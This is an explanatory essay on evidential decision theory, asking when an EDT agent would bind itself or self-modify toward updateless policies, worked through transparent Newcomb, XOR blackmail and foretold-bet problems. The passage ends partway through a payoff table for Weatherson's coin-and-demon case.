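# Whether evidential reasoners would self-modify toward updatelessness

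## Evidential decision theory and the idea of binding oneself

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. Its two main schools are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). An agent that follows EDT takes the act it would be gladdest to learn it had taken, while an agent that follows CDT takes the act whose effects it expects to be best. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, since the usual reason to be glad of an act is that it will have good effects.

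An EDT agent can sometimes foresee that its decision rule will later lead it to make a choice it now considers bad. If it can bind itself beforehand or rewrite the rule, it may do better by its current standards. Whether it would do so, and what kind of agent it would become, depends on the exact form of the rule.

### The evidential rule

Take a *world* to be one complete way things might be, including what the agent does. Let U(w) be the utility of world w to the agent, and let e be everything the agent has observed so far. The value of an act a is then

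V(a) = Σ_w P(w | a, e) U(w)

The sum runs over all worlds. P(w | a, e) is the probability of w given that the agent does a and has observed e. An EDT agent takes the act with the highest V.

CDT differs from EDT only in the probability it uses. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes a single formula for both theories with a blank where the probability goes. EDT fills the blank with the agent's credence in w conditional on the act, while CDT fills it with the agent's credence that w *would come about* if the agent performed the act. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows how these can differ. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will too, though the first toss does not affect the second. EDT agents treat their own acts as evidence in this way. Ahmed's book-length defence, *Evidential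 Decision Theory* (2021), advises agents to consider what their decisions reveal instead of what they cause.

### Playing against a copy

The difference is clear in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. The agent and its copy run the same program on the same inputs and cannot communicate. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each cares only about its own payoff.

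An EDT agent cooperates. If it cooperates, its copy certainly cooperates too, so V(cooperate) = 3. If it defects, the copy defects too, so V(defect) = 1.

A CDT agent starts from some probability q that the copy cooperates, and holds q fixed while comparing acts because its act can't causally affect the copy's choice. Cooperating is worth 3q. Defecting is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so the agent and its copy both defect and get 1 each.

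Causal theorists accept this arithmetic but deny that it settles anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes cooperation here as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a good sign but produces nothing good. Evidentialists can reply that the causal sum gives weight to worlds where one copy cooperates and the other defects, even though those worlds have probability zero. This dispute can stay open here. For self-modification, the relevant point is that an EDT agent *already* cooperates with others whose choices correlate with its own, before it has promised or rewritten anything. The copy doesn't have to be exact. If the two choices match with probability p, then V(cooperate) = 3p and V(defect) = 4 − 3p, so an EDT agent cooperates whenever p is above two thirds.

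### What an observation does

Most of the trouble comes from the e in the formula, which has received less attention than the a. In one example, an urn holds five red balls and five white. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a score that is highest on average when that probability is accurate. The agent states 1/2 before the first draw, and the first ball is red.

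The agent had assigned probability 1/2 to worlds where the first ball was white. The observation rules those worlds out, so the agent sets their probability to zero and scales up the rest to sum to one. Among the remaining worlds, the next ball is red with probability 4/9, and the agent reports this probability.

This is ordinary conditioning, and it is harmless in the urn case. But it also removes everything good or bad in the excluded worlds from the sum that defines V, however much the agent cared about it a moment earlier. Even if the agent's present act were somehow tied to what happens in those worlds, the tie would no longer affect V.

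### Choosing a policy in advance

An agent is *updateful* if it chooses each act by its expected utility given all that it has observed so far. EDT without qualification means this updateful version. The alternative is to choose once, for all occasions. A *policy* is a function from every observation the agent might make to the act it would then take; with two possible observations and two acts, there are four policies. An *updateless* agent picks the policy that is best by a fixed prior P₀ and follows it whatever it then observes. *Updateless EDT* gives a policy π the value

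V₀(π) = Σ_w P₀(w | π) U(w)

*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes the procedure as an algorithm. Before any input arrives, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and stores the best one. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the corresponding output. Philosophers call a judgement *ex ante* when it is made from the standpoint before the relevant observation, so an updateless agent acts on the policy that is best ex ante.

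Despite the name, an updateless agent can respond to what it sees. Its policy specifies an action for each observation, and those actions can all differ. Its observations just don't change how it weighs policies against one another. The urn example comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which uses it to make this point. Dai's algorithm has no Bayesian updating step, but when the first two balls drawn are red, its best predictions are 1/2, then 4/9, then 3/8, the same as a Bayesian's.

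The expected total score is a sum with one term for each possible history of draws, weighted by the probability of that history. Each prediction in the policy appears in only one term, so the agent maximizes the total by making the best prediction it can given each history. The weights don't affect which predictions are best.

For an agent that makes one observation and then one choice, the general version is

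V₀(π) = Σ_e P₀(e | π) Σ_w P₀(w | e, π) U(w)

Suppose the policy gives no evidence about how likely each observation is, and what follows an observation correlates only with the policy's entry for that observation. Then the best entry for e is the act that an updateful EDT agent with the same prior would take on seeing e, so the two agents behave identically. They can differ only if one of those conditions fails. The standard way to break one is to introduce a *predictor*, often called Omega, that forecasts the agent's choices and arranges the problem accordingly. If Omega acts on a forecast of what the agent would do on seeing e, the entry for e can matter in worlds where the agent never sees e.

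### Two separate questions

EDT and CDT differ in how an agent evaluates an option, while updateful and updateless agents differ in what they evaluate and which probabilities they use. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats these distinctions as independent, so any position on one can be combined with any position on the other.

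| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Probabilities it uses | Against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | single acts | conditional on the act and all observations | cooperates |
| CDT | single acts | causal effects of the act, given all observations | defects |
| Updateless EDT | whole policies | fixed prior, conditional on the policy | cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | whole policies | fixed prior, causal effects of the policy | defects |

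In the copy game, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so updatelessness makes no difference and the verdict depends only on whether the theory is evidential or causal. The reverse is true in other problems, such as transparent Newcomb, where the agent sees the result of a prediction before it acts. There, EDT and CDT agree with each other, and both updateless theories disagree with them. The two questions are easy to confuse because the best-known updateless proposals also cooperate with copies, so a reader may attribute that cooperation to updatelessness when it comes from correlation.

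MacDermott and colleagues caution that an updateless agent must both choose among whole policies and evaluate them without conditioning on its observation. If it compares policies using probabilities already conditioned on that observation, it will almost always act just as it would have by comparing single acts.

### Binding and rewriting

An agent *binds* itself when it makes it certain now that it will follow a given policy later. It might do this through a contract, a machine that enforces the choice, or a resolution it cannot go back on. Binding oneself by changing one's own decision procedure is *self-modification*, and the resulting agent is the original agent's *successor*.

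None of this requires departing from EDT. DiGiovanni (2024) stresses in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that committing to a policy is itself an act, and an EDT agent evaluates it like any other, by how good the news would be that it had committed. Once the agent has committed, the acts that the policy forbids are no longer available, and EDT compares only available acts. An EDT agent that keeps a commitment it made yesterday is therefore still following EDT today, even if it would have chosen differently without the commitment.

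Binding oneself can help even when there is no predictor. Meacham discusses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, ever faster, finishing within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which lowers her total by 10. If her choice about one piece is no evidence about her other choices, accepting each piece is better news than refusing it, because no single piece makes the difference between a finite number and an infinite one. She therefore takes them all and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing everything would have left her at 0. If she can bind herself at the start to accept only the first hundred pieces, she keeps Eden and gets nearly all of the apple.

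Binding and updatelessness are closely related but use different probabilities. An agent that binds itself weighs policies by its probabilities at the moment of binding, which are already conditioned on everything it saw earlier, while an updateless agent weighs them by a prior that it never updates on observations.

An agent is *reflectively stable* if it would keep its decision procedure when free to rewrite it. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, calls this reflective consistency and argues that no procedure can be stable in every possible situation. He imagines a superintelligence that reads a parent's thoughts and will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent picks between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering consequences. Any sensible agent that could rewrite itself to do this would, which hardly counts against its original procedure. Stability therefore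 depends on the problems an agent expects to face. Yudkowsky limits the test to problems where the agent's treatment depends on its decision, or on a predictor's forecast of that decision, and not on how the agent reaches it. He also knew of no formal way to compute the expected utility of an entire decision algorithm, so he argued from particular problems.

An agent may want to bind itself for reasons that have little to do with EDT. It may expect to forget what it knows, to come to care only about money, or to give in to the temptation to drink if it goes to the bar. Meacham excludes these cases by considering only agents who expect to update by conditioning, keep the same utilities, and follow their decision rule. If such an agent still wants to bind itself, the reason must be its decision rule or its situation.

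### Where the ideas come from

The debate began with a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. A predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second box visibly holds a thousand dollars. EDT agents take only the opaque box and CDT agents take both. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, distinguished evidential from causal expected utility and favored the causal kind. Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision rule is itself a decision problem, so one can ask whether a rule recommends adopting itself.

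The updateless idea in its present form developed largely on the web forum LessWrong. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009. In this problem, an agent is asked to pay for a benefit it could have had only if a coin had landed the other way. Wei Dai's post followed on 13 August, but did not yet use the word "updateless". The same community began calling an agent's successor the "son of" the original agent's theory. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would write a "son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, this successor takes one box if Omega examined it after its creation, but both boxes if Omega had examined only its parent.

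The evidential counterpart is harder to describe, because an EDT agent cares about correlations between its actions and outcomes whether or not the actions cause the outcomes. Yudkowsky claimed that, on a large class of problems, both evidential and causal agents would choose to imitate his timeless decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a computation that may be running in many places. That leaves open what an EDT agent would choose to become in general. An EDT agent that can rewrite itself uses its current probabilities to compare the procedures it could adopt, and picks the one whose adoption would be the best news.

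## How to test whether an agent gains by binding itself: transparent Newcomb

Whether an agent gains by binding itself in a given problem is a matter of subtraction. It works out what it expects to get if it stays as it is and what it expects to get under the best policy it could tie itself to, then compares the two. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix what the agent believes now, including everything it has observed so far.
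2. List the policies to which it can bind itself.
3. Forecast what it will do if it stays unbound, and value that by its present beliefs.
4. Value each policy on the list by the same beliefs, and pick the best.
5. Subtract the cost of binding.

If c is the cost, the gain is

G = max_π V(bind to π) − V(stay unbound) − c

V here is the ordinary EDT value, given what the agent has seen so far. The agent binds if G is above zero.

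In step 3, the agent should forecast what its decision rule will lead it to do when the time comes, even if it now hopes to turn down money later. Step 4 uses the agent's present beliefs because its later beliefs would only reproduce its later choice.

### Both boxes in view

Transparent Newcomb is the standard case. A small box holds $1,000. A large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on what a predictor forecast about the agent, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The agent can see into both boxes and can take both or only the large one. We assume it cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

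Transparent Newcomb goes back to Gibbard and Harper. In their version, which Greene quotes in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), the subject takes whatever is in the opaque box and learns what it is before deciding whether to take the thousand. Greene also warns that Gauthier and Parfit use "transparency" to mean that others can predict the agent, not that the agent can see into the boxes.

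An unbound EDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees. If the large box is full, taking both is worth $1,001,000 and leaving the small one is worth $1,000,000. If the large box is empty, the figures are $1,000 and $0. In the ordinary problem, leaving the small box is evidence that the large one is full, but here the agent can already see what the large box contains, so its choice gives it no further evidence. If it sees that the large box is full and takes both, it concludes that the predictor made one of its rare mistakes.

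*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gets the same figures for the full box, provided the agent gave some prior probability to taking both boxes. The predictor's 1% error rate helps meet this condition. If the predictor could never be wrong, "the large box is full and the agent takes both" might have probability zero, and the conditional probability EDT needs would be undefined.

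### What binding is worth

Now consider the agent when it knows how the problem works but hasn't yet seen the boxes. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will leave the small one *whatever the agent sees*, and that this forecast is right 99% of the time for every policy the agent might have.

If the agent stays unbound, it will take both boxes in either case, and the predictor will probably have foreseen this:

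V(stay unbound) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

If it binds itself to leaving the small box, then

V(bind) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

The difference is $979,000, so the agent would pay up to that amount to bind itself. In doing so, it accepts in advance the zero in the second sum. One time in a hundred, it will find the large box empty, leave the $1,000 anyway, and get nothing.

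Yudkowsky and Soares complain that precommitting takes foresight and planning and can use resources. That hardly matters with a million dollars at stake, but it could matter when the stakes are smaller. If the boxes held $10 and one cent, binding would be worth $9.79, so a contract costing $10 would not be worth signing.

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly this good. If it is right with probability p, binding is worth p × $1,000,000 and staying unbound is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Before costs, the gain is

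(2p − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

This is zero at p = 0.5005, so the break-even accuracy is 50.05%. José Bermúdez gives the same threshold for ordinary Newcomb, as quoted in *Against Newcomb* (2025). The thresholds match because, before the agent looks, its two policies have the same expected payoffs as the two acts in the ordinary problem. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calculates the expected payoffs in the ordinary problem when the predictor is right 75% of the time: $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking two. The formula above gives the same difference, $499,000.

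The transparent and ordinary versions differ at step 3. In ordinary Newcomb, an unbound EDT agent already takes only the large box, so it gains nothing by binding itself to do so, and any fee is wasted. In the transparent version, it has a reason to bind itself only because it expects that seeing what is in the boxes will change its choice.

The 99% figure also hides an assumption. The agent needs the predictor to be accurate about agents that bind themselves, which is not quite the same as being accurate about agents in general. Let b be the probability that the large box is full given that the agent binds itself to leaving the small one, and u the probability that it is full given that the agent stays unbound. Then the gain before costs is

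(b − u) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

So the agent gains by binding itself only if binding raises the probability of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point. That is a very small increase, but binding might not produce it. Suppose the predictor examined the agent last week, and nothing it examined bore on whether the agent would accept an unforeseen offer of commitment. Even if the predictor had an excellent record, b might still equal u, in which case binding would lose the agent $1,000 on average.

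### What exactly the predictor forecasts

So far the predictor has looked for agents that leave the small box in every case. Other rules are possible, and they change which policy is best. Dawn Drescher names the four policies in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* (2022). A *one-boxer* always leaves the small box, and a *two-boxer* always takes both. A *conformist* leaves the small box only if the large one is full, and a *rebel* leaves it only if the large one is empty.

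The table gives each policy's expected payoff under three rules, assuming the predictor is right 99% of the time about whatever it forecasts. The unbound EDT agent takes both boxes.

| Policy | Fills the large box if the agent would leave the small one whatever it sees | Fills it if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full | Fills it if the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one empty |
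|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxer | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Conformist | $10,990 | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Rebel | $10,010 | $10,010 | $990,990 |

The rule in the middle column is now the usual one. Yudkowsky and Soares take it from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), and MacDermott and colleagues use it too. Under this rule, the forecast doesn't depend on what the agent would do on seeing an empty large box, so the agent may as well take the $1,000 then. Doing so earns the conformist an average of $10 more than the one-boxer (a 1% chance of getting the $1,000) and lowers the break-even accuracy slightly, to about 50.025%.

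The commitment can also be narrower. An EDT agent already takes both boxes when the large one is empty, so it only has to bind itself for the case where the large one is full. If the only contract on offer required it to leave the small box in every case, step 2 would list only that policy. The agent would still sign, but signing would be worth $10 less to it.

If the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the large box *empty*, the best policy is the rebel's, which is to leave the thousand dollars when the large box is empty and take both boxes when it is full. An agent that binds itself to this policy expects to find the large box full 99% of the time. What an EDT agent would bind itself to therefore depends on the predictor's rule, which the name "transparent Newcomb" doesn't specify. Under all three rules, however, the agent would pay at least $979,000 for the best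 commitment.

In Gibbard and Harper's version, the predictor fills the large box if and only if it forecasts that the agent *will* leave the small one. The forecast therefore determines what the agent sees, which may in turn determine what it does. If the predictor forecasts that a rebel will leave the small box, the rebel sees that the large box is full and takes both. If the predictor forecasts that the rebel will take both, the rebel sees that the large box is empty and leaves the small one. Either forecast is false, however well the predictor knows the agent. No predictor can be right 99% of the time about a rebel, so the problem as described is contradictory when the agent is a rebel.

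For this reason Meacham, in restating the case, lets agents take the boxes only if their dispositions make a correct prediction possible. EDT agents qualify, since they take both boxes either way. Conformists raise the opposite problem, because either prediction about them would come true. Meacham supposes that the predictor is stingy and shows them an empty box, so they get $1,000. A generous predictor would make the conformist's policy worth the full $1,000,000, which is more than the one-boxer gets from a predictor that sometimes errs. The result of the test can therefore depend on how the predictor treats conformists, which most versions of the story don't specify.

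MacDermott and colleagues prefer to fix the problem rather than exclude players from it. They make the forecast depend on the agent's policy, or on one entry in it, instead of on the act itself. This removes the circularity and gives every policy a definite value, as in the table. For a predictor meant to respond to the whole policy, Dawn Drescher suggests showing rebels two empty boxes. This third arrangement of the money covers agents the predictor can't match to either of the first two.

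### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers it a ride to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, an EDT agent has nothing to gain by paying, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves it behind. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing the large box full. The agent's expected value is −$990,000 if it stays unbound and −$10,990 if it binds itself to pay. Binding itself gains the agent $979,010, the same as the best commitment under Gary Drescher's rule. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect the framing explains the difference, since refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life.

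### When the chance to bind comes too late

All of these sums start from a moment before the agent sees the boxes. If step 1 instead comes just after the agent has seen that the large box is full, staying unbound is worth $1,001,000 and binding itself to leave the small box is worth $1,000,000. The agent would have paid $979,000 for the commitment before looking, but now it turns down the same commitment even when it is free. Its decision rule and values haven't changed. It has learned that the large box is full, so the sum no longer includes the worlds in which its policy would have made the difference between a full box and an empty one.

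For an EDT agent, "too late" means after the observation. It doesn't mean after the forecast. If the predictor filled or emptied the box yesterday and the agent gets its chance to bind this morning, binding is still worthwhile so long as it is evidence about what the predictor did. (A CDT agent would need its chance before the forecast. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that works from the agent's DNA at birth, which leaves a CDT agent no later moment at which it would want to commit to one box.)

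Often an agent won't know that the problem is coming, and it may first learn of the predictor when it is standing in front of the boxes and has already seen the money. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, considers it uncontroversial that someone who knows of the set-up before the prediction should commit to taking one box if they can. He is much less convinced that people should bind themselves in advance in case they ever meet a Newcomb problem. To show why, he describes *Newcomb's Revenge*. A demon works out what you would do in Newcomb's problem and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only if you would have taken *two* boxes there. You can then take that box alone or take a visible $1,000 as well. Everyone takes both, but people disposed to take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and those disposed to take two leave with $1,001,000.

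The five steps can deal with this if the agent has opinions about which problem it is more likely to face. Suppose it considers a general commitment to leave the small box in transparent Newcomb, in the version where the prediction covers what it would do whatever it sees, and suppose the vengeful demon is right about that disposition 99% of the time. The commitment gains $979,000 if the agent meets the predictor and loses $980,000 if it meets the demon. So committing is worthwhile, roughly, when the agent is more likely to meet the predictor and the commitment costs little. Schwarz thinks nobody can say which is more likely without more information about the world. One reader replied under his post that people constantly judge one another's character and reward the trustworthy, whereas creatures like the demon are rare. That is plausible for people, but it makes the case for binding in advance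 depend on what sort of world the agent lives in, and an agent with different experience could reasonably decide against it.

An agent may know exactly what is coming and see that a commitment would be worth $979,000, yet find in step 2 that it has no way to bind itself. A resolution won't help if the agent is free to drop it, because it will do so on seeing the large box full, and the predictor will probably have foreseen that. Greene notes that both EDT and CDT agents tend to end up poor in a world of such problems. Meacham uses the case to show that EDT can fail to recommend itself, since it ranks the one-boxer's behaviour far above that of an unbound EDT agent. Meacham adds that the conflict goes away if the agent can bind itself before it looks, because a follower of EDT then behaves in the way EDT ranks highest.

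### Putting money in escrow

Dawn Drescher tried to write out such a commitment as an ordinary sequence of choices. Friends had told her that an EDT agent would notice how badly it would do and precommit. She agreed that, before learning what was in the boxes, the agent would have to understand the whole problem and have a chance to precommit. But when she wrote out the choices, she had trouble getting EDT to recommend the commitment.

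In her version the predictor is perfect, and the agent may put $1,001 in escrow before it sees the boxes. It gets the deposit back only if it leaves the small box. This removes the temptation, since taking the small box would gain $1,000 and forfeit $1,001. There are then four combinations:

| Before seeing the boxes | After seeing them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| escrow | leaves the small box | $1,000,000 |
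| escrow | takes both | −$1 |
| no escrow | leaves the small box | $1,000,000 |
| no escrow | takes both | $1,000 |

A *myopic* agent, as Dawn Drescher calls it, ignores how the first choice will affect the second. It sees a million available with or without escrow, so it has no reason to prefer escrow. If the deposit carried even a small fee or lost a little interest, the agent would prefer not to use escrow.

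A *sophisticated* agent predicts its own later choice and plans around it. It will leave the small box if it has made the deposit and take both boxes if it hasn't. This eliminates two rows of the table and leaves a choice between $1,000,000 with escrow and $1,000 without. She wanted this answer but wasn't sure it was justified. None of the texts she had read on sequential choice included a case where the likely payoffs at the last stage varied with what the agent had done earlier. She also worried about where the backward reasoning should start. EDT normally recommends taking both boxes when the last stage is considered on its own, and if that advice were held fixed, the deposit would only lose the agent $1,001. A *resolute* agent, which sticks to its earlier plan, would get the million but wouldn't need the escrow. She had more hope for an approach in which the agent suspects that it may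 be inside a simulation run by the predictor.

Her doubts about the sophisticated agent seem answerable. The escrow deposit changes the payoffs at the last stage, so the advice to take both boxes doesn't apply once the agent has made the deposit. EDT also doesn't need a special theory of sequences to count the deposit as good news about the large box. It values the deposit by summing over complete worlds, which include both what the agent does later and what the predictor foresaw. An agent that knows how it will choose already has the right probabilities for the sum.

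The myopic calculation goes wrong at step 3, because it credits the unbound agent with a choice that the agent won't make. How much this matters depends on how well the agent knows itself. Go back to the predictor that is right 99% of the time and looks for agents that leave the small box whatever they see. Let s be the probability the agent gives to being a one-boxer if it stays unbound, with the rest on being a two-boxer. By its own lights, binding is then worth

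(1 − s) × $979,000

This is the full $979,000 at s = 0 and $489,500 at s = 0.5. An agent that is sure it will leave the small box without binding itself values binding at zero, so it won't pay to bind. If it is wrong about itself, it will most likely find the large box empty.

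## When information makes the agent lose: XOR blackmail and foretold bets

In transparent Newcomb, an EDT agent ends up poor because it sees what is in the boxes before it chooses. In two other well-known cases, a true message about the agent's own choice leads it to act in a way it would have paid to prevent.

### The termite letter

Soares and Fallenstein devised the first case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), where an AI researcher demands $100 million from an agent that may be facing a scandal. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares replace the scandal with termites and call the case *XOR blackmail*.

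An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true. She also forecasts whether the agent would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these holds:

- the house has no termites, and the agent will pay
- the house has termites, and the agent will refuse

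The letter explains this rule. "XOR" means exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. "Blackmail" is a loose description, since the predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the agent has received the letter. If the agent pays, the house has no termites and the agent loses $1,000. If it refuses, the house has termites and the agent loses $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so an EDT agent pays.

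The sums look different before the letter comes. Say the chance of termites is 1%.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

Paying changes when the letter comes, but not whether there are termites. Expected damage is $10,000 under both policies, and the payer loses another $990 on average. An EDT agent that knows about the scheme in advance would therefore pay up to $990 to bind itself to refuse.

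If t is the chance of termites and d is the demand, binding is worth (1 − t) × d. The damage doesn't appear in this formula, but it limits what the predictor can demand, because an EDT agent holding the letter will pay anything less than $1,000,000. If the predictor demanded $999,000, binding would be worth $989,010, almost a hundred times the expected damage from the termites.

Once the letter has come, signing the same commitment would guarantee that the house has termites. The agent therefore values the commitment at −$999,000 and turns it down even if it is free.

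This also works with an imperfect predictor. Suppose her forecasts are right 99% of the time and she applies the same rule to them. An agent that refuses could have received the letter because it has termites and she forecast correctly (0.01 × 0.99), or because it has none and she made a mistake (0.99 × 0.01). These are equally likely, so refusing means a 50% chance of termites and an expected loss of $500,000. Paying means an expected loss of about $1,102. With these stakes, an EDT agent pays as long as her accuracy is above about 51.3%.

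### Whether to pay with the letter in hand

Evidentialists have two standard ways of denying that an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause. In the *tickle defence*, the agent already knows the desires that are moving it to act, so it learns nothing more from the act. *Ratification* requires an agent to choose an act that still looks best when it assumes it has decided on that act. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that neither helps here. Given the letter, there are termites exactly when the agent doesn't pay, so an agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays, and so does one that is already sure it will pay. The only exception is an agent that gives paying a probability of zero, because it then can't work out what paying would be worth.

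A CDT agent refuses to pay, because it treats the chance of termites as unaffected by its choice. Soares and Levinstein (2017) considered this plainly right in *Cheating Death in Damascus* and concluded that cases like this one show EDT to be "fatally flawed". They pointed out that the rate of infestation is the same however willing people are to pay.

An evidentialist can answer that once the agent has the letter, a perfect predictor has ruled out two of the four combinations of termites and payment. Either the agent pays $1,000 and the house is sound, or the agent refuses and the house is infested. The overall rate of infestation includes houses whose owners never got the letter, and the agent knows that its house isn't one of those.

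Both sides have their facts right, as an example with 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers shows. Among the payers, the 9,900 without termites get the letter and the 100 with termites don't. Among the refusers, only the 100 with termites get it. Payers who get the letter therefore do far better than refusers who get it, because payers with termites never receive one. But each group has 100 infested houses, and the payers have also given the predictor $9.9 million.

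This makes paying a bad policy, but it doesn't change the expected-value calculation of an agent that already has the letter. Whether an EDT agent would bind itself in advance doesn't depend on whether paying is rational at that point, because before the letter comes, the agent prefers refusing to paying by its own rule.

### Bets with a foretold result

In the second case, from Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007), an agent must bet on each baseball game in a series between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games.

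| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Without further information, an EDT agent backs the Yankees. But just before each bet, a perfect predictor of both the bets and the games announces whether the agent will win its bet. If the agent hears that it will win, the Yankees bet is worth $1 and the Red Sox bet $2. If it hears that it will lose, the Yankees bet is worth −$2 and the Red Sox bet −$1. Either way, the Red Sox bet looks $1 better, so the agent always backs the Red Sox and loses nine times out of ten.

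The predictor's announcement is free and true, yet it turns an average gain of $0.70 a game into an average loss of $0.70. Meacham calculates that over ten games the agent ends up $7 down instead of $7 up. He adds that an EDT agent able to bind itself would commit to betting on the Yankees before the predictor spoke, a commitment worth $1.40 a game.

Another example in Arntzenius's paper helps explain what goes wrong. A man named Harry faces the same two bets with no predictor, and he divides the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet". The Red Sox bet pays a dollar more in each case, so he concludes that it is better. He overlooks that his chance of winning depends on which bet he makes, since it is 90% with the Yankees and only 10% with the Red Sox. EDT normally avoids this mistake because it makes every probability conditional on the act. After the announcement, however,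 the chance of winning is either 1 or 0 whichever bet the agent makes. This removes the only consideration that favoured the Yankees, so the agent reasons as Harry did and bets on the Red Sox.

The same thing can be put more generally. Let I₁, I₂ and so on be the messages the agent might receive. Its present value for an act a is

V(a) = Σ_k P(I_k | a) V(a | I_k)

If it asks how highly it expects to value a after hearing the message, the answer is

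Σ_k P(I_k) V(a | I_k)

These are equal if the act provides no evidence about the message, but here it provides very good evidence. An agent that is almost sure it will back the Red Sox expects to hear "you will lose" 90% of the time. It values the Yankees bet at $0.70 now, but expects to value it at 0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × (−$2) = −$1.70 after the announcement.

Arntzenius regards a foreseeable shift of this kind as a defect in EDT. He argues that you should take the advice of a friend who started with your values and beliefs but has since learned more, and that your better-informed later self is like such a friend. An EDT agent has to reject this advice in the Yankees case, because an evidentialist friend who had heard the announcement would recommend the Red Sox every time.

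A causal agent backs the Yankees and makes money, but this result depends on Arntzenius's stated assumption that the agent has no opinion about which bet it will make. Without that assumption, an agent that was sure it would back the Yankees and then heard that it would lose its bet could infer that the Red Sox were going to win, and would then want to switch.

### Is the betting case fair to EDT?

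Arntzenius was answering the best-known argument for EDT, "Why ain'cha rich?", which is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem predictably end up richer than people who take two. If EDT agents predictably end up poorer at the ballpark, the same argument can be used against EDT.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, replied that Arntzenius's example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when belief in backward causation is coherent. They also objected that he averages the returns over the wrong population of acts.

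The set-up limits which agents can take part. Suppose an agent bets on the Red Sox when told it will win and on the Yankees when told it will lose. If the Yankees are going to win, either announcement would be false. An agent with the opposite habit causes the same problem when the Red Sox are going to win. Meacham excludes bettors who make the case impossible, which leaves only those who bet the same way whatever they hear. Asking how someone should respond to the announcement is then strange, because the predictor can reliably make it only to people who don't respond to it. This matters less for binding, because an agent choosing beforehand can compare "always the Yankees" with "always the Red Sox", and both are coherent.

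The complaint about averages is the same as the defence of paying for the letter. According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, Ahmed holds that what is foreseeable depends on the agent's evidence when it chooses, so we should compare bettors who have heard the same announcement. Within each of those groups, the Red Sox backers do better. Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging a decision rule by whether it agrees with EDT, so the argument for EDT assumes its conclusion. He admits that his own preference for comparing people for whom everything outside their control is the same also begs the question. His objection seems right, and it means that neither side can win this dispute by comparing how much money bettors make.

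Ian Wells describes another case, in which an EDT agent pays in a first round to restrict its own choices in a second. Ahmed answered that the comparison with CDT agents is unfair, because the two begin with different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, thinks the same objection could be made to Newcomb's problem, and offers a case that avoids it.

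In Weatherson's case, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly chooses Up or Down. A demon who can't see the coin then guesses how it landed. The demon wants to guess correctly, and he has already predicted what the agent would choose after each result. The agent's payoffs are as follows:

| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
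| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
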